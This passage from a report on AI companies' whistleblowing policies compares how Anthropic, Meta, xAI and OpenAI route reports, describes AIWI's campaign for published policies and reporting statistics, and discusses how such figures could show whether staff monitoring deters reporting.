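Reports at Anthropic go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concern that officer, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Meta told the Future of Life Institute that all reports under its new AI safety protocol would ultimately reach its chief AI officer, among others. If an employee believed that the chief AI officer had rushed a launch, her complaint would reach him, so anonymity would matter much more to her.

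Meta's score more than doubled in eight months, but the institute wrote that the company undermines its policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. An arbitrator has barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her critical memoir, and she faces fines of $50,000 for each breach.

xAI has given a reason for keeping its policy private, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025): it "Only applies to xAI employees." That is true of most staff policies, including some that other companies publish.

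In July, three months before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, the institute gave Anthropic and Google 10 on reports to outside safety organizations and gave the other three companies, including OpenAI, zero. The zero is too harsh for OpenAI's policy on external reporting in general, because the policy plainly protects reports to government agencies. But it does fit the gap that became important in October, since METR and Redwood Research are not government agencies.

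None of the 29 items covers staff monitoring, so a company could get full marks for confidentiality even if its security team were free to search access records to find out who wrote a report. OpenAI's sentence about hotline metadata is the most specific promise any of the five companies is known to have made on the subject.

### The campaign for published policies and results

AIWI launched a campaign in July 2025 to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and more than 35 signatories joined. AIWI argues that a policy contains procedures and guarantees, not trade secrets, so publishing it gives competitors nothing. Companies in other industries already publish theirs, including ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and the brewer Heineken.

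AIWI describes Anthropic as the first AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That is generous, since SB 53 was about to require an anonymous reporting channel when the policy appeared. The law does not, however, require companies to publish their policies. The campaign may also have helped, but OpenAI told AIWI that it was revising its policy before it received the group's comments.

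AIWI's second demand in the campaign is that companies publish how many reports they receive and resolve, how many people complain of retaliation, what share of whistleblowers later leave, and what share report anonymously. No major AI developer does so. The request is not unusual, since a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published some statistics on whistleblowing cases, most of them in the annual report. Anthropic has come closest. It has promised to monitor and review compliance with its policy, and has informally given METR some information about how staff use its channel. AIWI has no details of what Anthropic measures.

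Published totals of named and anonymous reports could give an early sign that monitoring deters people from reporting. Suppose a company receives 60 named reports and 20 anonymous ones in a year, then introduces a leak-tracing tool. The next year it receives 30 named reports and 20 anonymous ones, so the total falls from 80 to 50 and the anonymous share rises from 25% to 40%. Fear of being identified would explain why only named reports fell, whereas a drop in problems at the company would probably reduce both kinds. If staff also stopped trusting the anonymous line, both numbers would drop, and the company would appear to have fewer problems.

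Publishing small counts of reports can expose the people who made them. If a company announces that it received one report about cyberattack tests in the spring, everyone on the testing team will start guessing who made it. Yearly totals in broad categories are safer, though they reveal less.

In the same table, companies could publish the number of leak investigations, the number of employees whose messages investigators read, how often investigators came across a protected report, and how many of the people they searched lost their jobs within a year. A spy would learn almost nothing from those totals. An employee with $2 million at stake could use them to estimate her risk instead of relying on rumor, since she would know whether the company had read the messages of 12 people last year or 1,200.
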